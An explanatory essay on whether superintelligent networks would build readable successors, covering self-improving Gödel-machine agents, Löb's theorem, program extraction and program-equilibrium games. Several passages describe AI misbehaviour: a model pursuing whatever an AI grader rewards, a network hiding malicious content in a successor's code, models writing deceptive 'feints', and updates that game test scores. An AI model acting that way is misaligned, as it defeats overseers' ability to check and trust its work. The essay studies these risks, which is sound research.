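Yudkowsky and Marcus draw opposite conclusions from the proof, but they agree more than it seems. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind it to work for anything that people can definitely test, and thinks this includes making AI better at improving AI. Marcus says that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics and difficult almost everywhere else. They mainly disagree about how much other intellectual work can be checked as reliably as mathematics. A superintelligence would also have to excel in fields such as diplomacy, where nobody may know for years whether a decision was good.

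There are signs that AI can become much more capable in fields where answers can be checked than in other fields. thezvi judges that GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward. ARC Prize does not regard a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI because, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), the games are small, predictable worlds with fixed goals. Faisal reports that the benchmark's next version, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

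So these results cannot establish that today's methods will produce a system far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, but they are better evidence about which design is ahead. AlexNot is far behind GPT-6.2 Astra even on ARC-AGI-2, the test that Case and Danger built AlexNot for, although the two systems attempted different sets of puzzles. Nobody has a symbolic system that can do research across many fields. Even the critics who want more symbolic methods mostly want to combine them with neural networks, and in a hybrid that copes with unfamiliar situations, a network will probably make many of the important decisions.

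The first superintelligence is therefore very likely to have a large grown network at its centre, with readable programs as tools. The sooner it arrives, the more likely this is. NDTV quotes Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, as saying in October 2026 that superintelligence could be only a year to 18 months away, which would leave symbolic methods almost no time to catch up. Over several decades, a new idea could allow a symbolic program to come first. This could also happen if networks that are not yet superintelligent wrote such a program.

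## Whether a grown system would build a readable successor

If networks wrote the program that replaced them, superintelligences might be able to read each other's code. The person who replied to Marcellino guessed that networks would do this during the intelligence explosion, but gave no reason. A superintelligent network might, for example, want a successor that runs more efficiently, that others will trust, or whose goals it can check.

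Programs can be far cheaper to run than networks. The network that learned to add on a dial uses most of its about 225,000 weights for each sum, while the equivalent line of Python does one addition and one division. AlexNot's cost per puzzle is roughly a 14,000th of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but it solves far fewer puzzles. To save money, a network would therefore give programs only the jobs they do equally well. Programmers already make this kind of swap when they ask a language model to write a short text-matching rule to replace a trained classifier.

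Gaining others' trust would be a reason for a grown network to build a readable successor only if they insisted on being able to inspect it. They might, for example, refuse to sign a treaty with the network until they could analyse the system that would carry it out. The network would then have to weigh the treaty against the secrets and weaknesses that a readable design might reveal.

### Writing values down

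The best-known argument about goals is Wei Dai's reply to Paulson, who doubted that AIs would have explicit utility functions, meaning formulas that score each outcome by how much the agent wants it. Dai replied that repeated self-improvement would probably lead eventually to a utility function or some other stable, explicit statement of values. This would make an AI less vulnerable to manipulation and to gradual changes in its values, and would make coordination easier.

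Suppose that a network manages a forest, and that its concern for rare birds is only a tendency spread over millions of weights. It retrains itself to forecast fires better. The training shifts all the weights, and could weaken the tendency without the network noticing. A system that ranked its plans with an explicit formula would be safer:

```
value = timber - 50 * rare_birds_lost
```

It could replace its fire forecaster and then confirm that this line had not changed. But if a network estimates `rare_birds_lost`, retraining that network could change what counts as a rare bird without changing the formula. So Dai's argument supports readable values, but the mind that applies them could still be opaque.

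The network would also have to find out what its values are before it could write them down, and Minsky's Problem of Opacity applies to a mind examining itself. A mistake would change its values all at once, and a system following the new formula would then protect the mistake. Simple values are easier to write down correctly. Dai thinks AIs with simple values, such as wanting only paperclips, would have an advantage here, and calls this bad news.

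A cautious network could instead keep a frozen copy of itself to review what each new version does, because digital copies don't drift. This would work while the copy could still follow the new version's plans. As the gap in ability grew, the copy would become less able to judge those plans, and explicit values would become more attractive.

### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that would judge every change to itself by its present goals. It starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms (statements it may assume) that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment, and the utility function. In one sample axiom, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits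 are both 1.

The proof searcher looks for a piece of code that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof that running this code now would lead to higher utility than leaving the machine alone. Leaving it alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that rewriting now is better than waiting. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the code, which can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

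A Gödel machine could rewrite itself into unreadable code, because it has to prove only that a rewrite is useful. But it must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, so it would tend to favour designs that are easy to prove things about. People constantly adopt improvements that nobody has proved to be improvements, including most advances in training neural networks, so Schmidhuber is too quick to remark that humans cannot do much either if no proof exists.

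*Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 work on agents of this type, objects that any proof about the outside world depends on assumed probabilities, so its conclusions are no more reliable than statistical ones. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) still classes the Gödel machine as theoretical.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

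Another difficulty arises when the successor also acts on proofs. Suppose agent A acts only after proving from its axioms that an action is safe, and is considering handing over to B, a cleverer agent that follows the same rule with the same axioms. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that A can't predict B's actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as clever as B. A therefore needs a general argument that B's actions will be safe, because B will act only if it has proved the action safe and whatever these axioms prove is true.

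A cannot prove the middle step of this argument. Löb's theorem (1955) applies to any statement S and any proof system that can handle arithmetic. If the system proves "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true", it also proves S. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a system can therefore prove its own proofs of S are reliable only if it can already prove S.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", and we add "S is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that S has no proof in the original one. But S has no proof there exactly when adding "S is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "S is false" causes a contradiction,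 the original axioms already prove S.

So A can be sure that its successor B's proof of safety is right only for actions that A can already prove safe, and it therefore gains little from B's greater ability. A could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but each later successor would then need weaker axioms still. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed that simple designs either cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites or can put off an important task forever, because each version relies on a later one to do it.

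Despite Löb's theorem, A can prove ordinary facts about B's code. If B can spend money only through the repaired `pay` function, A can prove that B will never pay more than 500 euros at a time, whatever B later concludes. The difficulty arises when B's good behaviour depends on its future conclusions being true.

Researchers have suggested several ways around this problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the successor think but not act, perhaps by restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. An unchanging checker could then approve each action, much as the recipient of proof-carrying code checks each program. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the problem.

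Agents that reason with probabilities might also escape the problem Löb's theorem poses, because the theorem does not hold for such reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with this observation and sketches proofs that some of these agents would see no advantage in modifying themselves. One proof assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other. Demski and colleagues admit that this amounts to the agent having a "bold and unjustifiable" faith in its own decisions.

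MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and today's networks don't. A network that already relies on its own unproved judgement could also rely on it to build a readable successor. Löb's theorem therefore limits how certain the network could be about the successor, but does not stop it from trying to build one.

### Testing instead of proving

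The most successful systems derived from the Gödel machine no longer rely on proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that edits its own code and tests the result. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools. The agent reads logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and stores it in an archive if it can still edit code. It then picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants, and repeats the process.

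After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and a way for the agent to review its own work. Versions without the archive, or without self-modification, did worse.

All these improvements are in the readable code around the language model, so a person can look up what changed and when. But the model, a neural network, still controls the system, and its weights stayed the same throughout, as did the rules for choosing agents from the archive.

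Later systems can change more of themselves or choose better among changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes into account how well an agent's descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that produces the edits. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that such work has mostly changed how the agent makes decisions, leaving open whether the software around it can evolve too.

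Testing does little to keep goals stable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved that no checker that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Like Turing's halting proof, the proof uses an update that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker concludes. Checking with limited tests avoids this problem but measures something narrower than real improvement. Moser and colleagues constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true one. For instance, with each update an agent might pass one more of 100 test tasks while failing two more of the thousands that nobody tests.

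A checker can still avoid ever accepting a bad change if it is allowed to reject some good ones, as a Gödel machine does. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that requires statistical evidence for each change and limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes. But the quality of the evidence depends on the chosen evaluation, so a network that cared about something its tests could not measure would still have a reason to want a successor it could analyse.

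### Extracting code from a trained network

One way to get such a successor is to translate the network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this automatically for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a memory of what they have read. For each task, they looked for the smallest network that made no mistakes, then simplified its weights without changing what it did.

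In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the memory took many slightly different values, but these formed just four clusters. Four clusters can represent two binary digits, and here one was the latest digit of the answer and the other was the carry. The method listed which cluster followed which, then searched for short formulas that gave the same results:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
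```

Here `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers, and `b` is the carry. The `^` operator sets `next_a`, the new digit of the answer, to 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. The second line sets the new carry to 1 when at least two are. This is the carrying method children learn in school, and Michaud and colleagues formally verified that the program works for any binary numbers.

The method produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed when the network's memory was too noisy to form clean clusters or stored information as continuous quantities. Extracted code can also be hard to read. Before simplification, a program for adding the last five numbers in a list began with unexplained constants such as 198 and 483. The simplified version plainly stored five numbers and added them up.

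In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse of what Tracr does by translating small trained transformers into a version of RASP. They then removed every part that made little difference to the output. For a network that finds the most common letter in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

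Extracting programs worked best on networks that had learned a general method. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Where the networks coped with the longer inputs, the researchers could extract programs on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 formal-language tasks. They had no success with networks that failed on longer inputs. They counted an extraction as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs. Such agreement is good evidence of how the network usually works, but the program could leave out a rare and dangerous exception.

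Researchers have translated only some parts of real language models into programs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude write Python programs that imitate attention heads, the separate units of a model's attention mechanism. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three models raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. This is less impressive than it sounds because they replaced the easiest heads first. In one model, deleting the first quarter or so of these heads did no more harm than replacing them. The programs also reproduce only which parts of the text a head attends to, while weights still determine what the model does with the information from those parts.

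### Writing the successor from scratch

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon proposed another route in 2024, which they call constructability. Language models would write an AI in plain code instead of translating a network. People and other programs could review and test each improvement separately before accepting it. Early versions would include small networks for narrow jobs, and later ones would need fewer of them.

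Their main precedent is the chess engine Stockfish. Between versions 1 and 10, before it used a neural network, its rating rose by nearly 800 points while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. So a readable program can become far better than any human without becoming much longer. But Stockfish's developers eventually adopted a neural network.

Segerie and Gédéon tried out the idea by building a flower detector. They broke the task into parts, with petals and a central disc making up a flower head, and trained a tiny network to recognise each part. On a test in which half the pictures showed one class of flower, mostly daisies, their system was right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary network of similar size scored 92%, so the structured system made three times as many mistakes.

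The test provides little evidence about plain code, since networks still did the recognising and people had to sort the training pieces by hand. It was also a small prototype, built with the help of much weaker AI than today's. But it illustrates that when people choose a system's parts, the system may lose useful information that doesn't fit any of them.

Segerie and Gédéon say that the main uncertainty is whether general, human-like ability requires a connectionist system. They roughly estimate that a readable mind might take 100 million lines of code, about as many as Apple's macOS. Someone who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would have about 10 million concepts, and the estimate allows ten lines for each. It assumes that each concept fits into ten lines and that someone knows what to write in them.

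A network that writes its own successor might also hide something in it. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write code that looks innocent but does something malicious, and good entries look like ordinary mistakes. Segerie and Gédéon assume for now that deep deception is not a serious problem. If it is serious, reviewers would have to find nearly every bug, or require a strict coding style and proofs.

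### Cheaper proofs

Such proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

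In both mathematical projects, people had already found the proof, and the agents had to fill in the details and write it in a formal language. Nobody has even an informal proof that a particular mind is honest. The theorems were also easy to state exactly. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. The classification takes much longer to state, but every term in it has an exact definition.

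Good conduct is harder to define, though a readable design would help. Suppose that a successor keeps its beliefs in a named list and can speak only through this function:

```
def tell(sentence):
    if sentence in beliefs:
        send(sentence)
```

Anyone can prove that a readable successor never tells others something it doesn't believe. Nobody knows how to write down that requirement for an ordinary neural network. But the successor could still sell a car by saying that the car passed inspection, without mentioning that this was nine years ago. It could also avoid learning inconvenient facts. Ruling out each trick takes another requirement, and making proofs easier doesn't help anyone find the missing ones.

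### Knowledge that may not fit into readable text

The main objection to a readable successor is that a capable mind's knowledge may be too extensive and irregular for anyone to analyse as text. Huang and colleagues think whole language models are unlikely to reduce to simple programs, because the models' training data is so varied.

A counting argument gives some support to this worry. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ strings at least ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can have a description that short. Trained weights are not random strings, and many can probably be compressed, but the fact that a network works doesn't show that it has a short description.

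One reply is that long descriptions can still be easy to analyse. A telephone directory barely compresses, but anyone can check an entry without reading the rest. If most of a mind's knowledge consisted of separate facts, its successor could store them in a vast, readable database. Recognising a face or judging a negotiator's mood may be different, because thousands of weak clues may all matter at once. A program for that might consist of a million lines like this one:

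```
score += 0.013 * clue_48210
```

This is plain code, but it is a neural network in all but name.

A more hopeful possibility is that the clues look irregular only because people lack the right concepts. The networks that multiply on a dial seemed messy until researchers arranged the numbers by exponent. Researchers have also extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing network, and taught them to grandmasters. A superintelligence could find many more such concepts. The work of Huang and colleagues suggests that networks with general methods are easier to turn into code, and a superintelligence would presumably have many general methods. But their evidence comes from tiny networks and artificial tasks, and a mind may need many exceptions as well as general methods.

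So far, researchers have extracted complete programs only from small networks with narrow jobs, and nobody has written a plain program with general ability. A partly readable successor is therefore more likely than a fully readable one, at least at first. A superintelligent network could move its arithmetic, its records, its spending limits and perhaps a statement of its values into code, because programs do these jobs with little computation and their owner can check them. It would have less reason to replace the part that makes difficult judgements if the replacement were worse at them. It might accept worse judgement if rivals would make valuable agreements only with a system they could read.

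## What a rival can learn from a readable program

Rivals would have reason to insist on a readable partner if reading its program made agreements with it safer. Researchers usually study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, researchers tried out a game of this kind in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* uses the traditional payoffs:

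| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3 points each | 0 for the first, 5 for the second |
| **First player defects** | 5 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 point each |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same is true for the second player, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Promises don't help, because a player who has promised to cooperate still gains by defecting.

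### Cooperating with exact copies

Now suppose that each player submits a program to play the game, and each program receives the other's text before it chooses. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces this idea to a 1988 article by Howard and its formal definition to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004.

Two copies of a program called CliqueBot form a program equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by switching programs alone:

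```
def clique_bot(their_code):
    if their_code == my_code:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Here `my_code` is the program's own text, which it can reproduce with a standard programming trick. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and both programs cooperate, so each player gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets at most 1 point, so neither player has a reason to switch.

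This cooperation is fragile. If one player adds the comment `# version 2` to their program, it works as before, because computers ignore comments, but the two texts no longer match and both programs defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that the same thing happens if one program is written in C++ and the other in Python. A designer could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones belonged on it. Superintelligences from different companies or states would almost never have identical code, so CliqueBot would be of little use to them.

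### Cooperating because of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that responds to what the other program does instead of how its text is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

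Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is harder to see because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The result follows from Löb's theorem: a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. The same theorem makes it hard for a machine to trust its successor.

Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument has five steps:

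1. A is true exactly when B has a proof, and B is true exactly when A has a proof. This is just what the two programs do.
2. Suppose that "A and B" has a proof. Then A has a proof, and so does B.
3. By the first step, B and A are then both true.
4. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. In symbols, with □ meaning "has a proof", this is □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). The proof system can work this out for itself from the text of the two programs.
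5. By Löb's theorem, the proof system therefore proves "A and B".

Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. Löb's theorem shows that these proofs exist. This rules out mutual defection, which would otherwise be consistent with the FairBots' rule, since a FairBot that finds no proof defects.

The argument does not require the two programs to have the same source code. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, as do some FairBots with different proof systems. Two rivals could therefore build their machines separately and still reach agreement this way, provided each machine can prove that the other will cooperate.

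### Limiting the search

FairBot may have to search for ever, which no real machine can do. Critch's 2016 paper therefore gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, apply it to DupocBot, whose name stands for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation":

```
def dupoc_bot(their_code):
    if find_proof(their_code, "it cooperates with me", k):
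        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The function `find_proof` tries every text of up to k characters and returns true if one of them is a valid proof. With a limit of 10 characters, DupocBot would always defect, because no proof about another program is that short. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, is more than enough to prove what a program does if it always makes the same move. A theorem shows that two DupocBots cooperate whenever k is above a certain threshold, but it does not give the threshold's value.

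Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science students and academics, and around 95% guessed that both programs would defect. They usually reasoned that the first program must prove that the second will prove that the first will prove something, and so on without end. The proof that the programs cooperate avoids this regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence has a proof, the programs will cooperate".

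Searching in this way would still take far too long. With 100 possible characters, there are 10 to the power of 200 texts that are 100 characters long. But as Critch and colleagues point out, the search ends in a tiny fraction of a second if the program tries the right proof first. Each player could therefore send a suitable proof with its program, as the owner does in proof-carrying code, and the other would only have to check it.

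Cooperation is also possible without certainty that the other program will cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with at least probability q. When q is 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots with a large enough search limit defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot. The argument is the same as for two DupocBots, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

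Critch and colleagues draw a lesson from this for institutions such as companies. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither knows much about the other. If they reveal their inner workings while each is disposed to defect once it can predict that the other will, the predictions can be self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues suggest that an institution should adopt policies more like DupocBot's before it reveals its inner workings. The comparison is loose because nobody can prove theorems about an organisation's staff, but a superintelligence made of explicit code would be much closer to the programs in the theorem.

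As of 2022, nobody had proved what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 for a proof system they defined. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and their argument relies on this symmetry.

DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate with it. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot will defect against it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns the first statement into the second. It also turns any proof of the first into an equally long proof of the second, because Duclaux and colleagues designed their proof system to treat the two actions alike. Since both programs have the same search limit, either both searches succeed or both fail.

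If both searches succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved the false statement that CupodBot cooperates, and the system proves only true statements. So both searches fail. Without a proof, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so they score 5 and 0, respectively. This happens whatever the search limit is.

CupodBot can read every line of DupocBot and still fail to prove that DupocBot will defect. A program that cooperates when it lacks such a proof can therefore end up worse off, even if its rival was not written to exploit anyone.

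### A short program that experts misread

Duclaux and colleagues put their whole framework into the proof checker Lean. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. The result decides 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program paired with itself.

The work also exposed an error about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program will defect", and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues had set an exercise, marked "easy", whose intended answer was that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough search limit, DIMCID defects against every program.

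The reason is that, in logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so "if I cooperate, the other program will defect" is true if DIMCID defects. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore also proves this statement, and DIMCID defects when it finds a proof of the statement. Löb's theorem then shows that it does defect, whatever the other program is like. DIMCID is only a few lines long, and the experts who invented it still misjudged its behaviour. A superintelligence would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also have to read much longer programs.

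The nine undecided pairings show another limit. One pairs DupocBot with a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. That program cooperates with DupocBot only because its search for a proof that it is facing CupodBot fails. To predict this cooperation, DupocBot has to prove that a search of length k fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit into k characters. If it can't, DupocBot will defect against a short, readable program that cooperates with it.

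These difficulties give designers a reason to write programs that are easy to prove things about. Critch and colleagues observe that DupocBot cooperates only when it can verify, within its limit, that the other program will cooperate, so it defects against a program too tangled to verify, even one that would have cooperated. If enough rivals behaved like DupocBot, a hard-to-analyse superintelligence would keep missing out on deals.

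Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program that could read each other perfectly, with slightly different payoffs. Programs that scored above average became more common. All of these populations ended up cooperating fully, as did 97.5% of populations with ten kinds of program. This is encouraging, but the outcome depends on which programs the researchers include. Mutual defection also remained an equilibrium, so if all the readable programs had started out defecting, none would have gained by switching alone.

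### Unfair bargains

Programs that can read each other can sustain many outcomes besides fair cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that any combination of scores the players can produce by choosing their moves independently is a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least a certain minimum. That minimum is the lowest score to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state the theorem precisely in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

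In the Prisoner's Dilemma this lowest score is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least 1. Very unequal bargains are therefore possible. Suppose both players submit the same program, which defects if the other program's text differs from its own. If the texts match, it cooperates 40% of the time when playing for the first player and always when playing for the second.

The first player then averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2 points and the second averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. This is a bad deal for the second player, but any other program would get them at most 1 point. The first player can't do better by switching either, so this pair of programs is a program equilibrium, just as two copies of CliqueBot are.

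### Threats that only readable programs can make

In some games, reading can even leave a player worse off than if neither side could read the other's program. Suppose each player has a third move, "wreck", which works like defecting but also takes 2 points from the player who uses it and 10 from the other player. Without readable programs, nobody would use it, because defecting always scores 2 points more. Both players would defect and get 1 point each.

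Suppose both players submit the same program, which checks whether the two programs' texts match. If they differ, it wrecks. If they match, it defects for the first player and cooperates for the second, so the first gets 5 points and the second gets 0. A second player who submitted any other program would get at most −9, by defecting while the first player's program wrecks. So the second player accepts 0, although each player would have got 1 if neither could read the other's program.

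The threat works because the second player can read the program and see that it will carry out the threat, even if doing so leaves its owner worse off. A human who made the same threat might be bluffing. Barasz and colleagues note that programs can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. Their example, TrollBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other program would cooperate with one that always defects, so it rewards behaviour that a sensible designer would avoid. They don't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, but a superintelligence might write a program like this on purpose to extract concessions.

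One answer is that readable programs make refusals believable too. Suppose that one player in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has committed to DupocBot. The other player might submit a program that cooperates only 40% of the time and demands full cooperation in return. DupocBot can't prove that this program will cooperate, so it defects. Nobody can get 5 points from DupocBot, so the other player's best choice is a program that DupocBot can prove will cooperate, which earns 3.

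Refusing an unfair demand works well if the refusal comes first and the other player knows it won't change. If the demand comes first and is just as fixed, the second player does better by giving in, which earns 1.2 points instead of 1. If each side commits before reading the other's program, one may make an unfair demand that the other is committed to refusing, and both will get 1. Readable programs therefore give each side a reason to commit first, and both may commit too early.

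Nobody has a general solution to the problem of choosing between several cooperative outcomes when the players prefer different ones. Barasz and colleagues say that FairBot and its relatives do not solve it. They expect games with more than two players to be harder still, such as one where three programs must divide a prize by majority agreement.

Even programs designed to encourage cooperation can clash. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, strategies are short documents in plain English, which a language model reads to work out what each strategy would do. One player at a time either splits a sum of money equally with the other or takes it all. A strategy called Cooperation Coalition shares with cooperators but takes from anyone who is generous to exploiters. Another, Chivalry, takes from anyone who would take from a player who always shares.

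Both strategies are meant to protect cooperation, but Cooperation Coalition takes from an innocent because the innocent is generous to exploiters. Chivalry then takes from Cooperation Coalition, which takes from Chivalry in return. They conflict because they have different rules for treating a third party. Each can already read the other perfectly well, so better reading would not resolve the conflict.

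The same tournament also gives evidence in favour of readability. Mirror, which shares with another strategy only if that strategy would share with it, came first out of nine. The strategy that always took the money came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. With the payoffs in this game, receiving one more share makes up for giving about five, so a strategy can gain by sharing with several others if this persuades one more to share with it. The payoffs between real rivals may be much less favourable to such generosity.

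### Finding faults in the code

A rival that reads a program can also look for ways to exploit it. The simplest weakness is cooperating with everyone, and Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take advantage of that. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates, and gets 5 points instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

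Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against unconditional cooperators by comparing them to a cold virus. The virus could in theory mutate to make its host much sicker but almost certainly won't, and nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading it. Still, the owner of a harmless system that always cooperates would be unwise to let a PrudentBot read that system's code.

Faults are a more common weakness. Anyone who reads the original payment program can spot the confusion between euros and cents and then ask for 50,000 euros. The owner can also read the program and repair the fault before showing it to anyone. But the owner has to find every serious fault, because a rival can exploit any that remain. Proofs help the owner, but only against faults that the specification covers.

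The 2013 tournament shows how faults of this kind can matter. Some of its 21 entries searched their rivals' code for suspicious words. According to a comment on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013), one entry cooperated with a rival because the rival's code contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with a program that always defects, because such a program contains none of the words it was looking for.

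The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. Their success was partly luck. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, only one of the three stayed in the top three on average. The new leader defected against everything except three simple programs that always cooperated. The runner-up had defected against every opponent in the original tournament. So reading code still didn't lead to victory, and programs that read it badly lost points to programs that nearly always defected.

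The entrants were hobbyists with little time, and many were not used to the programming language. Today's AI systems read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models examined 239 programs and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a program that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random strings, so an AI can evidently manage without most of the clear names that may help human readers.

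In this test, the model only had to predict what the programs would do against one very simple opponent, and it still got about one in eight wrong. Newer models would presumably do better. But a rival deciding whether to rely on a treaty would need to know how a program behaves against every opponent, including one trying to provoke it into a mistake.

The same researchers had language models write programs for repeated games, letting them read the opponent's previous program each time. Only models told to deceive often wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead the other side. Being able to read code limited deception in these experiments but did not eliminate it. Deceptive models gained something from cooperative ones, but not much, because the cooperative models added defences against tricks they had seen. When the researchers modelled which types would spread over time in the repeated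 Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, models that maximised their own score displaced both.

### Secrets in a faultless program

A program with no faults at all can still give away too much. Suppose that a superintelligence uses this program to buy a machine:

```
def accept(price: Euros) -> bool:
    return price <= 740
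```

Even if a buyer's program does exactly what its owner wants, a seller who would have settled for 500 euros can read its price limit and ask for 740. The buyer gains nothing from the program being readable, except perhaps the assurance that the seller won't walk away over a misunderstanding.

The two sides could agree to use programs that read each other's limits and set the price halfway between them. If the seller would accept no less than 500 euros and the buyer would pay no more than 740, they would trade at 620. But the buyer would gain by writing a lower limit into the program, and the seller by writing a higher one. Each could prove from the code that the other's program will split the difference, but could not tell whether the limit written in it is the true one. If both exaggerated too much, no price would be acceptable to both programs.

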